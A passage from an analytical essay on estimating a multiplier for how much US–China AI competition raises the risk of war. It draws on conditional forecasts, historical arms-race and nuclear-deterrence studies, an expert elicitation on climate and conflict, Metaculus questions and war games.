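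Sentinel, an organisation that watches for global catastrophes and draws its forecasting team from Samotsvety, already publishes paired forecasts. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, reported one about an agreement among US states to elect the president by national popular vote. The forecasters put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% if the agreement reaches its threshold and survives, and at 1.6% if it does not reach it. They gave it a 12.5% chance of reaching the threshold, and weighting the two forecasts by that chance gives about 1.65%. An ordinary forecast of civil war would therefore include a factor of only about 1.03 for the agreement, although its full effect is a factor of 1.25. One forecaster estimated an increase from 2.5% to 7%, much larger than the increase in the pooled forecast.

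The AI version is harder to write because "without AI competition" can mean several things. AI progress might stop at today's level, it might continue without either government treating it as a contest, or the two countries might agree on limits. A multiplier for competition needs the second meaning, because a forecaster who imagines a world with no advanced AI would also remove AI's effects on trade, growth and ordinary weapons.

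A conditional forecast can also pick up the wrong cause. Suppose forecasters give a 6% chance of war if Washington and Beijing sign an AI agreement and 16% if they don't. Much of the difference could arise because governments sign agreements when relations are already good. A condition that has little to do with diplomacy, such as a technical barrier that stalls AI progress everywhere, would avoid most of this problem. But Metaculus annuls the half of a conditional pair whose condition fails, as it did with the cruise missile pair. Forecasters who expect AI progress to continue will therefore expect their answer about a stall never to count, and will have little reason to think hard about it.

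An easier option is to ask each forecaster for a total risk estimate and then for an estimate without AI competition. The answers can't be scored, but they would at least show which forecasters have already made a large allowance for AI and which have made none. Until someone runs such a survey on a US–China war, an analyst has to assume a range for k. For the 15% estimate, a range of 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable, given how many forecasters probably start from history or from Taiwan. Dividing 15% by these values gives a baseline without AI of between 10% and 15%.

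### A war over Taiwan could come first

The best argument for the upper end of that range is that the United States and China may fight over Taiwan before AI has much influence on either government. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and criticizes most AI forecasts for treating a conflict over Taiwan as a conflict about AI, when Beijing has had other reasons to want the island for decades.

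The evidence for an early war is mostly military. China is building special barges for landing troops and rehearsing landings with civilian ferries, and its exercises around Taiwan are now frequent enough that one could quickly turn into a blockade. Some analysts think China wants its armed forces to be ready by 2027, their centenary. Chinese leaders may also have motives for acting soon that don't depend on AI. They may see the next few years as their best chance, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country relative to the United States, and Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

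The post cites Manifold prices of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author considered the 22% a little high and had bet against it. The argument also relies on a change in AI forecasts: some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s. The author concedes that anyone confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

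Many China specialists doubt that an invasion of Taiwan is close, and Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* collects several of their statements. In May 2026 the Economist Intelligence Unit called a direct invasion unlikely, chiefly because the United States might intervene. Amanda Hsiao said in March that China's purge of its top commanders had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years. The Asia Society also judged forceful unification unlikely in 2026, since an invasion would be a huge political gamble for Xi. Forecasts were also low, with Polymarket traders giving a 2% chance of an invasion by the end of June 2026 and Improve the News' *Metaculus* listing a 10% chance of an attack or blockade at any time that year.

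These objections concern the next year or two, so there is still plenty of time for a war before 2035. But they weaken the claim that Taiwan will come first, because each year of delay moves the likely date of a war further into the period when AI could affect the decision.

Taiwan and AI are also hard to separate as causes of war. Taiwan makes many of the advanced chips that both countries' AI companies depend on, and the post accepts that developments in AI could change whether and when Beijing invades. A war would in turn probably destroy much of the island's chip industry, and the post cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up. That could slow the AI competition that analysts expect to raise the risk of war later. Or leaders might realise during the fighting how important AI is and start attacking each other's chip factories and data centres.

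If the argument is even partly right, k should not apply to the whole period. Suppose that half of the cumulative hazard in the 15% forecast comes from the years before AI matters, and that the other half already contains a factor of 1.5. Only the later half needs correcting:

H without AI = 0.081 + (0.081 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.135

That converts to a baseline of about 13%, compared with 10% if the forecasters had applied the factor throughout. The analyst's own multiplier should likewise apply only to the later half. With a multiplier of 2, the chance of war before 2035 is about 17%. Doubling the hazard for the whole period would give about 24%, because it would also double the risk of a war that AI did not help cause.

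## Deriving a multiplier from past arms races, power shifts and new weapons

The multiplier of 2 in that example was only an illustration. One way to find a better-supported number is to compare how often war followed when some condition was present with how often it followed when the condition was absent. The ratio of the two frequencies is a candidate for m:

m = P(war with the condition) ÷ P(war without it)

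No war over AI has happened, so the condition has to be something that AI competition resembles or affects. Researchers have tested whether arms races, shifts in power, nuclear weapons and trade affect the risk of war.

Arms races give the simplest example. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) examines disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. One table covers 257 such disputes between major powers. An arms race preceded 53 of them, and 14 of those 53 became wars. Of the other 204, 17 became wars.

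With an arms race: 14 ÷ 53 ≈ 26%

Without one: 17 ÷ 204 ≈ 8.3%

m = 26.4% ÷ 8.3% ≈ 3.2

If the table is taken at face value, an arms race roughly triples the chance that a dispute ends in war. But the table contains only 31 wars, so the 95% confidence interval for this multiplier is wide, from 1.7 to 6.0.

Even if the 3.2 multiplier is right, it is too high for most baselines. It compares disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not, whereas a baseline from past wars averages over both. Of all 257 disputes, 12% became wars. The rate for disputes that followed an arms race was 26%, which is only 2.2 times as high. An analyst who starts from the historical average should therefore multiply by 2.2. Using 3.2 would repeat the mistake described earlier with the nuclear forecasts by Hu and colleagues.

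### How the arms-race ratio shrank

The first well-known estimate was far higher. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) fitted a curve to each major power's military spending to smooth out short-term jumps. He then multiplied the two sides' growth rates before each dispute to get an index that was meant to be high only if both were arming quickly. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71, so the rate of war was about 19 times as high after an arms race. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of escalation, and drew lessons for the debate about SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

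Critics soon replied, including Weede (1980) in a response also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*. Much of the argument was about how Wallace had coded his cases. Most of his wars were pairs of countries from the two world wars, with each pair counted separately. Those pairs are not independent tests, because once Germany was fighting France and Russia in 1914, Britain's entry was partly a consequence of the same war. Another of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War.

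Wallace's index had problems too. Because it multiplied the two sides' growth rates, it could give a high score when only one side was racing. For example, growth of 30% on one side and 3% on the other gives the same product, 90, as growth of about 9.5% on both. Other researchers also could not reproduce Wallace's scores.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the finding for major powers between 1816 and 1970 with a different index and different coding. He found that 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up became wars, and that almost 77% of the wars began without such a build-up. In one version of his results, war followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without, so disputes with an arms race became wars 1.9 times as often. He saw no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation.

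| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 6.3 to 60 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 0.6 to 6.0 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6.0 |

The intervals in the table come from applying a standard formula to the counts. The formula treats every dispute as independent, and since many are not, the true uncertainty is larger. With 12 wars in the data, Diehl's interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 3.2, so his failure to find an effect does not show that there is none.

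Sample tried to settle the disagreement by combining the arms-race measures of Diehl and another critic, Horn, with different sets of disputes. The relationship between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and it changed little when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. She also found that many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as arms races without escalation involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. If the arms race continued, a crisis that ended peacefully in 2027 would therefore offer little reassurance about the rest of a forecast period that runs to 2035.

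All three studies begin with a dispute that has already broken out, so they miss a possible benefit of arming. If an arms race makes both sides too cautious to start disputes, it could lower the chance of war even though the disputes that do occur are more dangerous. A full multiplier needs both parts:

m = (ratio of dispute rates) × (ratio of escalation rates)

If arms races prevented half of all disputes, the multiplier of 3.2 would fall to 1.6. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) tested this possibility in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, using a list of arms races compiled without regard to whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, meaning states that see each other as competitors and threats, from 1816 to 1993. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, so the data show no sign of a deterrent effect that would lower the multiplier.

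### Rivalry may cause both the race and the war

Hostility can lead countries both to buy weapons and to fight, so an arms race could predict war without causing it (confounding). In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

A made-up example shows how large a spurious ratio can be. Suppose that 30% of disputes between bitter enemies become wars, that 5% of other disputes do, and that arms races don't affect either figure. Suppose also that bitter enemies account for 85% of disputes that follow an arms race and 13% of those that don't. Then 26% of disputes that follow an arms race will become wars, compared with 8% of those that don't. These are the percentages in Sample's table, even though preventing arms races would not prevent any wars in this example.

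Gibler and colleagues provide the best evidence that confounding does not fully explain the link between arms races and war. Their sample contained only rivals, so they compared rivals that raced with rivals that did not. They also used a statistical model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of wars, and arms races remained associated with both. But some rivals are much closer to war than others, and those are probably the ones that arm fastest. Governments also buy weapons because they expect to fight soon, in which case the expectation of war causes the arms race.

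Whether a warning sign causes war or only precedes it matters most to people who want to reduce the risk. A forecaster can use the sign either way, but a funder deciding whether to support an agreement on AI needs to know how much the AI race itself raises the risk, since the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan after signing one. The AI race is also partly a product of their rivalry, which the baseline already includes.

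### Expected shifts in power

Arms-race data measure spending, but leaders who worry about AI may care more about what a rival will be able to do in ten years. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war through the commitment problem described earlier. If the shift is slow, the rising state can offer concessions now that make up for what its rival will lose later, but if it is large and sudden, the rival may stand to lose more than the rising state could concede in time.

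Powell applies the same mechanism to surprise attacks by states that would gain from striking first, and to bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. Taiwan could be one of those things if control of its chip factories would help decide which country leads in AI.

His argument implies that no single multiplier m fits every version of AI progress. It could stay near 1 if leaders expect AI to strengthen both countries gradually and by similar amounts, but it could be much higher if one government expects the other to gain a decisive lead within two years.

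Testing the theory is difficult because it concerns the shifts in power that leaders expect, while most data show only the power that countries already have. Counts of past power transitions, such as Allison's, cover shifts identified in hindsight. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model's predictions of each state's future power as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. When one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

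That supports a multiplier above 1 for a country that expects to fall behind, but it doesn't supply a number for AI. An analyst would first have to estimate how much a lead in AI changes the chance of winning a US–China war, and no past war could show this. A model based on past changes in power is also poorly suited to a technology that people fear because it might break with past patterns. If leaders expect a sudden AI breakthrough, they could be much more afraid than such a model would predict.

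### Nuclear weapons, and what happens with almost no wars

Nuclear weapons seem a closer match for advanced AI than battleships do, because they took only a few years to change what great powers could do to each other. But estimates of their effect on war differ by a factor of millions.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop "precipitously" when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that by Rauchhaus's 95% interval, pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both states had them. The middle of that range gives a multiplier of less than one in two million when both states have nuclear weapons.

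Steward, an Air National Guard officer with a doctorate in mathematics, traces the absurd figure to a problem called separation, which arises when the event being studied never happens in one of the groups. If no two nuclear powers in the data ever fought a war, the best fit is that nuclear weapons make war impossible, and the ratio of the risk without them to the risk with them is infinite. A standard regression then has no finite estimate. Software may still print an enormous number with a narrow interval, which makes the result look precise even though the evidence for it is missing.

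Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the analysis with methods they considered more appropriate. One was Firth regression, which adds a small penalty to keep estimates finite. They found that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons.

Their result depends heavily on the Kargil War, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999. Steward notes that a difference of about 100 battle deaths decides whether the conflict counts as a war. He gives the odds for non-nuclear pairs relative to nuclear ones, so dividing 1 by his figures gives the multiplier for nuclear weapons.

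| Treatment of the Kargil War | Multiplier for both states having nuclear weapons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 0.62 | 0.03 to 11 |
| A war | 2.1 | 0.3 to 13 |

Reclassifying one small conflict thus changes the estimate from a 38% cut in risk to a doubling. Bell and Miller's intervals allow both a very large reduction and a tenfold increase, so they have not shown that nuclear weapons fail to deter, only that the wars alone provide little evidence either way.

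Even the single case is hard to interpret. The Kargil War began a year after Pakistan's nuclear tests, which may have emboldened Pakistan to send troops across the line that divides Kashmir. But War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* examines the conflict and rejects that explanation. If the tests had nothing to do with the war, it should not be counted as evidence about nuclear weapons, regardless of how many people died.

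### Choosing what to compare with

Besides having few wars to study, the analyst needs to know how often the nuclear powers would have fought without nuclear weapons, and a large dataset can give a misleading answer. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, counted 44 pairs of nuclear powers between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 years of observation in total. The 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons provide 513,622 years. Most of these pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had no reason to fight and no way to reach each other. Including them makes a world without nuclear weapons look safer than it would be for real rivals.

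The average conflict level, on a measure that combines the severity and hostility of disputes, was 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for non-nuclear pairs. This gives a naive multiplier of 25, but much of the difference probably existed before the countries had nuclear weapons, because countries with dangerous enemies are the most likely to build them.

The nuclear pairs are also a mixed group. Of the 44, 25 had no conflict, including allies such as France and Britain. If Kargil counts as a war, all nuclear pairs together had one war in 1,115 years of observation, or 0.09% a year. The five pairs with the most conflict (India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Russia, US–Pakistan and Russia–China) had one in 193 years, or 0.5% a year, which is almost six times as high. Selecting pairs because they had conflicts inflates the higher rate, and including pairs like France and Britain lowers the other.

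One remedy is to compare the same countries before and after they acquired nuclear weapons. By Steward's figures for the Cold War, disputes involving these countries were a third as likely to become wars once they had the weapons. That gives a multiplier of about 0.33 and avoids comparing countries as different as India and Tanzania. But much else changed over those decades, including wealth, trade and alliances. The figure also includes disputes with non-nuclear states, so it isn't an estimate for disputes between two nuclear powers.

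Bailo and Goldsmith used a more careful version of this idea, called synthetic control, to test the theory that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war but encourage smaller clashes. For each pair of countries they studied, they combined other pairs into an artificial comparison that tracked its level of conflict before both sides had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real pair's level of conflict diverged from the comparison's afterwards. Only one of their three cases (India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–US) fitted the theory.

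The method suits a technology that only a few countries have, but it needs many years of data from before and after the technology arrived, and AI is too recent to provide the later data. A regression on countries with the most advanced AI would have one relevant pair, the United States and China, and a few years of peace. With no wars between them in the data, it would have the same separation problem as Rauchhaus, and its estimate might imply that AI makes war impossible.

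A few crises that ended without nuclear war would also be weak evidence that the risk was low. Steward lists three in which nuclear war seemed a real possibility: the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 73% chance of avoiding it in all three. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists later militarised crises between India and Pakistan in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war.

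### Trade as a multiplier below 1

Multipliers from the historical literature can also lower the risk. Bruce Russett and John Oneal reported in 2003 that moving a pair of countries from the 10th percentile of economic interdependence to the 90th cut the risk of a fatal dispute by 32%, a multiplier of 0.68.

AI competition could remove some of this protection by reducing trade. Russett and Oneal's 27% reduction in risk from US–China trade is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.73. If AI competition returned trade to its starting level, the risk would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4. Controls on advanced chips affect only a small part of the two countries' trade, so this factor is an upper limit for the effect of lost trade, not a forecast.

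Even this limit may be too high. A fatal dispute can involve a single death, and the factors that prevent border shootings may do less to prevent a war over Taiwan. Countries that trade heavily also tend to be rich and to belong to the same international organisations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of trade. Trade and peaceful relations encourage each other. Global trade was at a record high shortly before the First World War.

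### Whether the results transfer to AI

The arms-race studies define a race by military spending. Most spending on AI comes from companies that hope to sell it, and the same model can write advertisements or plan an air campaign. A rival government might therefore find AI investment less threatening than a new fleet. But although it can count ships, it may have no good way to judge how capable a secret AI system is. If leaders assume the worst, the race could be more dangerous than we would estimate from spending alone.

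Kempkey and colleagues suggest that it could also matter whether the new technology favours the attacker or the defender. They think the technologies used in the war in Ukraine arguably favour defence, but that later AI weapons could favour attack. They treat the effect of smaller wars on the risk of great-power war as a multiplier, and argue that battlefield tests of AI weapons are likely to speed up military competition. They assess the multiplier's direction but not its size.

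An AI race could also end with one side far ahead, so studies of pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons are relevant. Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars in such pairs. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict but no increase in war, apparently because states expand their interests once they have nuclear weapons. If a lead in AI has the effect Bell and Miller found, it might produce more confrontations at sea without making war much more likely. But unlike the states in those pairs, the US and China could both threaten nuclear retaliation in a crisis.

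Sample's later work raises the most serious doubt about applying the arms-race ratio to the United States and China. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the analysis to disputes among all states. Over the whole period, mutual build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major powers and between two minor powers, but not between a major power and a minor one. For the years after the Second World War, she found no pattern of escalation among major powers.

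The post-war major powers are the closest available comparison for the United States and China, and they suggest a multiplier near 1. But they fought very few wars, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence, as it was in Diehl's table. Two of her other findings point in different directions. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances, and Taiwan is a territorial dispute, though the United States claims none of the territory. But build-ups made no difference in disputes between a major power and a smaller country, and a crisis might well begin that way, between China and the Philippines for example.

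These results support a multiplier of roughly 1 to 2.2. The upper figure comes from Sample's 1997 table and applies if an AI race is as dangerous as the old arms races and the whole association is causal. An analyst who puts more weight on confounding by rivalry and on the absence of a pattern since 1945 would choose 1. The geometric midpoint, the square root of 2.2, is about 1.5. Choosing it is a judgement about how much to discount the evidence, and someone who discounts it more heavily could reasonably choose 1.2. The range covers only AI as an arms race, so a sudden shift in power of the kind that worries Powell could justify a higher multiplier.

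Even 1.5 may be too high if the baseline comes from forecasters, who presumably accounted for the existing competition between the United States and China in ships, missiles and nuclear warheads. Sample's ratio compares countries that were in an arms race with countries that weren't. An AI multiplier for the United States and China should reflect the effect of adding a second race to one already under way, which none of these studies measured.

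## Deriving a multiplier from experts, conditional forecasts and simulations

When there is no close historical match, an analyst can estimate the multiplier from people's judgments or behaviour. A panel of experts can estimate how much AI changes the risk of war. Forecasters can estimate the chance of war with and without some development, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a candidate for m. Both methods measure what informed people believe. A war game can put players through the same crisis with and without AI systems to measure how they act, though only in a setting where nobody can get hurt.

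### How a panel put numbers on climate and conflict

The best precedent for an expert panel comes from climate research. By 2019, American military advisers had been calling climate change a "threat multiplier" for more than a decade, usually without saying how large the multiplier was. Scholars still disagreed about whether a changing climate had caused much conflict. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) looked for agreement among them using expert elicitation, a structured way of interviewing specialists to obtain probabilities.

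The organisers considered about 65 scholars and invited 12, seeking a mix of disciplines, career stages and opinions about how strongly climate affects conflict. Eleven accepted. Panel members recalled in New Security Beat that the group included some of the people who had disagreed most loudly in public. James Fearon, who later wrote the sceptical essay on AI and nuclear deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, was also a member.

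Each expert read a briefing book of research and then was interviewed for six to eight hours. To counter overconfidence, the interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, had the experts explain how they could be wrong, and challenged them with the interpretations of colleagues who disagreed. Each expert estimated the share of conflict risk over the past century that was related to climate, giving a best estimate and the 1st and 99th percentiles. They also divided 100% probability among five possible effects of climate, from a substantial decrease in risk to a substantial increase.

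The group then met for two days of discussion, and afterward the experts could revise their answers individually. The answers changed little, so the published spread consists mostly of disagreements that the discussion didn't resolve.

The experts' best estimates of the share of past conflict risk that climate had influenced ran from 3% to 20%, and every expert's range included 10%. The panel thought poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent fighting mattered much more. On average, the experts estimated that climate had substantially increased the risk in 5% of past conflicts. Their average estimate of the chance of a substantial increase was 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 15% for the past and from 10% to 50% for 4°C.

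All these figures are for conflict within countries, such as civil wars. The panel left out wars between countries, so only its method applies to a US–China war.

### What the answers imply for a multiplier

In Hendrix (2019), panel member Cullen Hendrix described the result for 4°C as a "five-fold increase". The number appears to come from dividing 26% by 5%. But those percentages are the chances that climate substantially raises the risk of conflict, so a fivefold rise in them doesn't mean that the risk itself rises fivefold.

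Suppose a "substantial" increase means that the risk doubles, and ignore smaller changes. The average multiplier at 4°C is then:

m = 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 1 = 1.26

The average multiplier would reach 5 only if the risk rose more than sixteenfold in the 26% of cases with a substantial increase. The panel defined a substantial increase as one with severe and widespread impacts, not as a numerical factor, so its answers can't be converted into an exact multiplier.

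The estimates for the past century are easier to convert. If s is the share of the risk that would disappear without the cause, then:

m = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

| Reading of the panel's answers | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Climate accounts for 3% of past risk (lowest best estimate) | 1.03 |
| Climate accounts for 10% (within every expert's range) | 1.11 |
| Climate accounts for 20% (highest best estimate) | 1.25 |
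| 26% chance that 4°C of warming doubles the risk | 1.26 |
| 26% chance that 4°C of warming triples the risk | 1.52 |
| "Five-fold increase" | 5 |

Even the first three rows are probably too high as multipliers for the number of conflicts. Climate can influence a conflict that would have happened anyway, and it sometimes reduces the risk. Mach and colleagues also defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so part of the 3% to 20% could represent deadlier or longer conflicts rather than additional ones. A panel on US–China war should ask only about the probability that a war begins, because that is what the baseline measures.

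### What it would take to repeat the exercise for AI

Most of the materials already exist, because Mach and colleagues deposited their interview protocol, response sheet and briefing book in a public repository at Stanford. The main burden would be time, since 11 interviews of six to eight hours each take 66 to 88 hours before the group meets, and the original exercise produced 950 pages of transcripts.

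The organisers would first need to define the cause more precisely than the climate panel did. Hulme's *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* objects that the study leaves unclear whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The difference is large, because droughts and floods affected societies long before human-caused climate change. "AI" is just as ambiguous. One expert might think of targeting software, another of a race to build AGI and a third of American controls on chip exports, so an average of their answers would not estimate the effect of any of these.

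Choosing the panel would matter as much as choosing the questions. People who work on AI risk usually already think the risk is large, so a fair panel also needs China specialists and scholars of war who have no particular interest in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make a preventive war less likely, notes that writers, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, "vary dramatically" in how likely they think such a war is. Interviews of several hours could establish whether these writers disagree about the technology or about how governments would react to it.

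The same paper argues that even incomplete reassurance might work on rivals who fear that the United States will build AI capable of easily overpowering them. American restraint would only need to make them confident enough not to attack until the strategic situation changes. If that is right, the risk could barely change until their fear drops below some threshold, and then fall sharply. The experts should therefore estimate m for several levels of competition, much as the climate panel did for 2°C and 4°C.

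The climate panel also assumed that societies would stay at their current level of development as the planet warmed. An AI panel could likewise assume that the dispute over Taiwan, trade relations and the two countries' nuclear forces stay as they are. That would isolate the effect of AI on the existing rivalry, but it would leave out any effect AI has by changing those conditions, such as a ban on chip sales leading to a wider collapse in trade.

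An expert panel on AI and war would have much less evidence to draw on than the climate panel did. The climate experts had decades of data on rainfall, temperature and civil wars, yet out of 16 possible causes of conflict, they ranked climate as the one whose influence was most uncertain. A narrow range of estimates from the AI panel would therefore be harder to believe than a wide one. The panel would be most useful for recording the reasons behind each estimate, so that readers could discard those that rest on assumptions they reject.

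### Dividing one conditional forecast by another

Conditional forecasts are much easier to obtain. In will_aldred's Metaculus question pair about American sea-launched cruise missiles, *US SLCM 2030 → US-China war before 2035?*, forecasters gave a 10% chance of war with the missiles and 4% without them, a ratio of 2.5. There were only six forecasters, so the ratio could have changed a lot if one or two of them had changed their minds.

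A larger crowd would not remove the confounding, since Washington is more likely to field new missiles when it expects trouble with Beijing. Suppose the chance of war is 12% if relations are tense and 2% if they are calm, and that the missiles make no difference to either figure. If relations are tense in 80% of the futures with the missiles and 20% of the futures without them, the forecasts should be:

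With the missiles: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%

Without them: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

Rational forecasters could thus have produced this pair while believing the missiles had no effect on the risk. The opposite error is possible too. If the missiles deter China, but Washington deploys them only when war is already likely, the ratio could be above 1 even though the missiles reduce the risk.

In will_aldred's *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan? → US-China war before 2035?* (2024), the forecasts of war were 5% if the US makes the threat and 4.9% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.02. This is surprisingly low, because the US would almost certainly make such a threat during a severe crisis, which should raise the ratio even if the threat itself had no effect. It seems more likely that the 22 forecasters didn't think very hard about a branch that would probably never be scored than that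 they expected the threat to deter China just enough to offset the added risk from the crisis. A separate Metaculus question put the chance of such a threat before 2030 at only 3%.

Metaculus has other pairs about a US–China war, with conditions that include China's economy overtaking America's, Xi Jinping still leading China in 2030, and American nuclear weapons in Japan or the Philippines. None of these is about AI. One possible AI condition is whether the US government will take control of an American AI company or project before 2029, a question listed on the page for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). In November 2025, 80 forecasters gave that a 20% chance, which is high enough for both halves of a pair to be worth forecasting carefully.

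A government takeover would have the same problem as the missiles, since fear of China is an obvious reason for it. Forecasters could partly correct for this by assuming that relations in 2029 are about as good as they are now, then estimating the chance of war by 2035 with and without a takeover. The difference between the two estimates would then owe less to background hostility. But if a takeover would itself worsen relations by alarming Beijing, this method would miss that part of its effect and make m too low.

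### Forecasts that mention AI but give no ratio

Some forecasts about AI and war do not yield a multiplier, though they look as if they should. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) reported predictions that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commissioned from Metaculus' professional forecasters, who are among the most accurate 2% on the site. The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. They also gave a 19% chance that a sea or air incident between the two countries' forces would cause military deaths before 2028.

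The forecasters predicted each event separately, so their forecasts don't show whether one affects the other. If AI in American nuclear command makes no difference, the chance of an incident is 19% with or without it. If it triples the risk, the chance is about 14% without it and 41% with it, and weighting these by 80% and 20% also gives 19%. To get a multiplier, the organisers would have had to ask for the chance of an incident with and without AI in nuclear command.

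The exercise also showed that such a condition is hard to write, because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret. The question therefore counted only systems that became public knowledge by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would adopt the technology and a 35% chance that the public would find out, for a combined 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. A country that is more likely to use AI can therefore have a lower forecast because it is better at hiding its use. A conditional pair built on this question would compare known use with everything else, including secret use.

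Some of the forecasters' reasons supported a multiplier below 1. They noted that shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody, and that better tracking might let the two militaries keep further apart. But they expected more activity in the South China Sea to raise the multiplier.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* comes closer to the right subject. In 2024 its 36 forecasters had a median of 10% and an average of 13.5%, because a few people gave much higher figures. By late 2025 Metaculus showed 8%, from 60 forecasters. The question has no partner about a world without AGI, so the nearest comparison is the site's forecast of 22% for a third world war before 2050. Converting both to annual rates gives:

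After AGI: −ln(1 − 0.08) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.7% a year

Before 2050 in general: about 1.1% a year

The ratio is about 1.5, which matches the midpoint from the arms-race studies, probably by coincidence. The 22% comes from a much larger group and already covers any years after AGI that fall before 2050, so the ratio is smaller than it would be against a forecast for a world without AGI. The two questions may also define a world war differently. If the AGI question counts wars that begin before AGI arrives, its 8% covers more than five years and the ratio is too high.

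The forecasters also disagreed widely. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a range of 3% to 20% around the 10%. Over five years, those two figures would imply ratios of about 0.6 and 4. This question gives someone who already accepts a multiplier between 1 and 2.2 little reason to change it, though it shows that a figure above 2.2 is not unusual among regular forecasters.

### War games and the frequency of war

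In a war game, players take the roles of officials and respond to a crisis. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* separates games that train people from games meant to answer a question. Some of the latter explore an unfamiliar problem, and others are meant to be played many times so that analysts can draw inferences from the results. Only repeated games could support a multiplier. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that arguments about AI destabilising crises had relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games that were better at giving perspective than at evaluating strategy.

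A recent game at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, shows how much the designers decide in advance. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) is a journalist's account of playing it. Congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington played Chinese generals during a standoff over Taiwan. They could activate an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences and had been 95% accurate in tests. They chose to use it but required a human to approve any shot. The system still malfunctioned and killed American sailors, because the designers had scripted that event.

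How often this game ends in war is little evidence of how often military AI malfunctions, because the designers made it malfunction every time. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a human in control, however dangerous the crisis became, which suggests that real commanders might also be slow to hand decisions to AI. But American players in a conference room may be a poor guide to what Chinese generals would do.

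A game also begins with a crisis that may never happen. The chance of war by that route is:

P(war) = P(crisis) × P(war given the crisis)

If 30% of wargames about a crisis end in war and the crisis has a 10% chance of occurring, the probability of war from that crisis is 3%. The wargames provide only the 30% figure, which is itself doubtful because players know that nobody will die, that the game will end within hours, and that the organisers probably want something interesting to happen.

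### Comparing two versions of the same game

Comparing two versions of a game avoids some of these problems, provided that the versions differ only in the AI and players are assigned to them at random. If players are too bold, their boldness affects both results, so the difference can still indicate whether AI makes war more or less likely.

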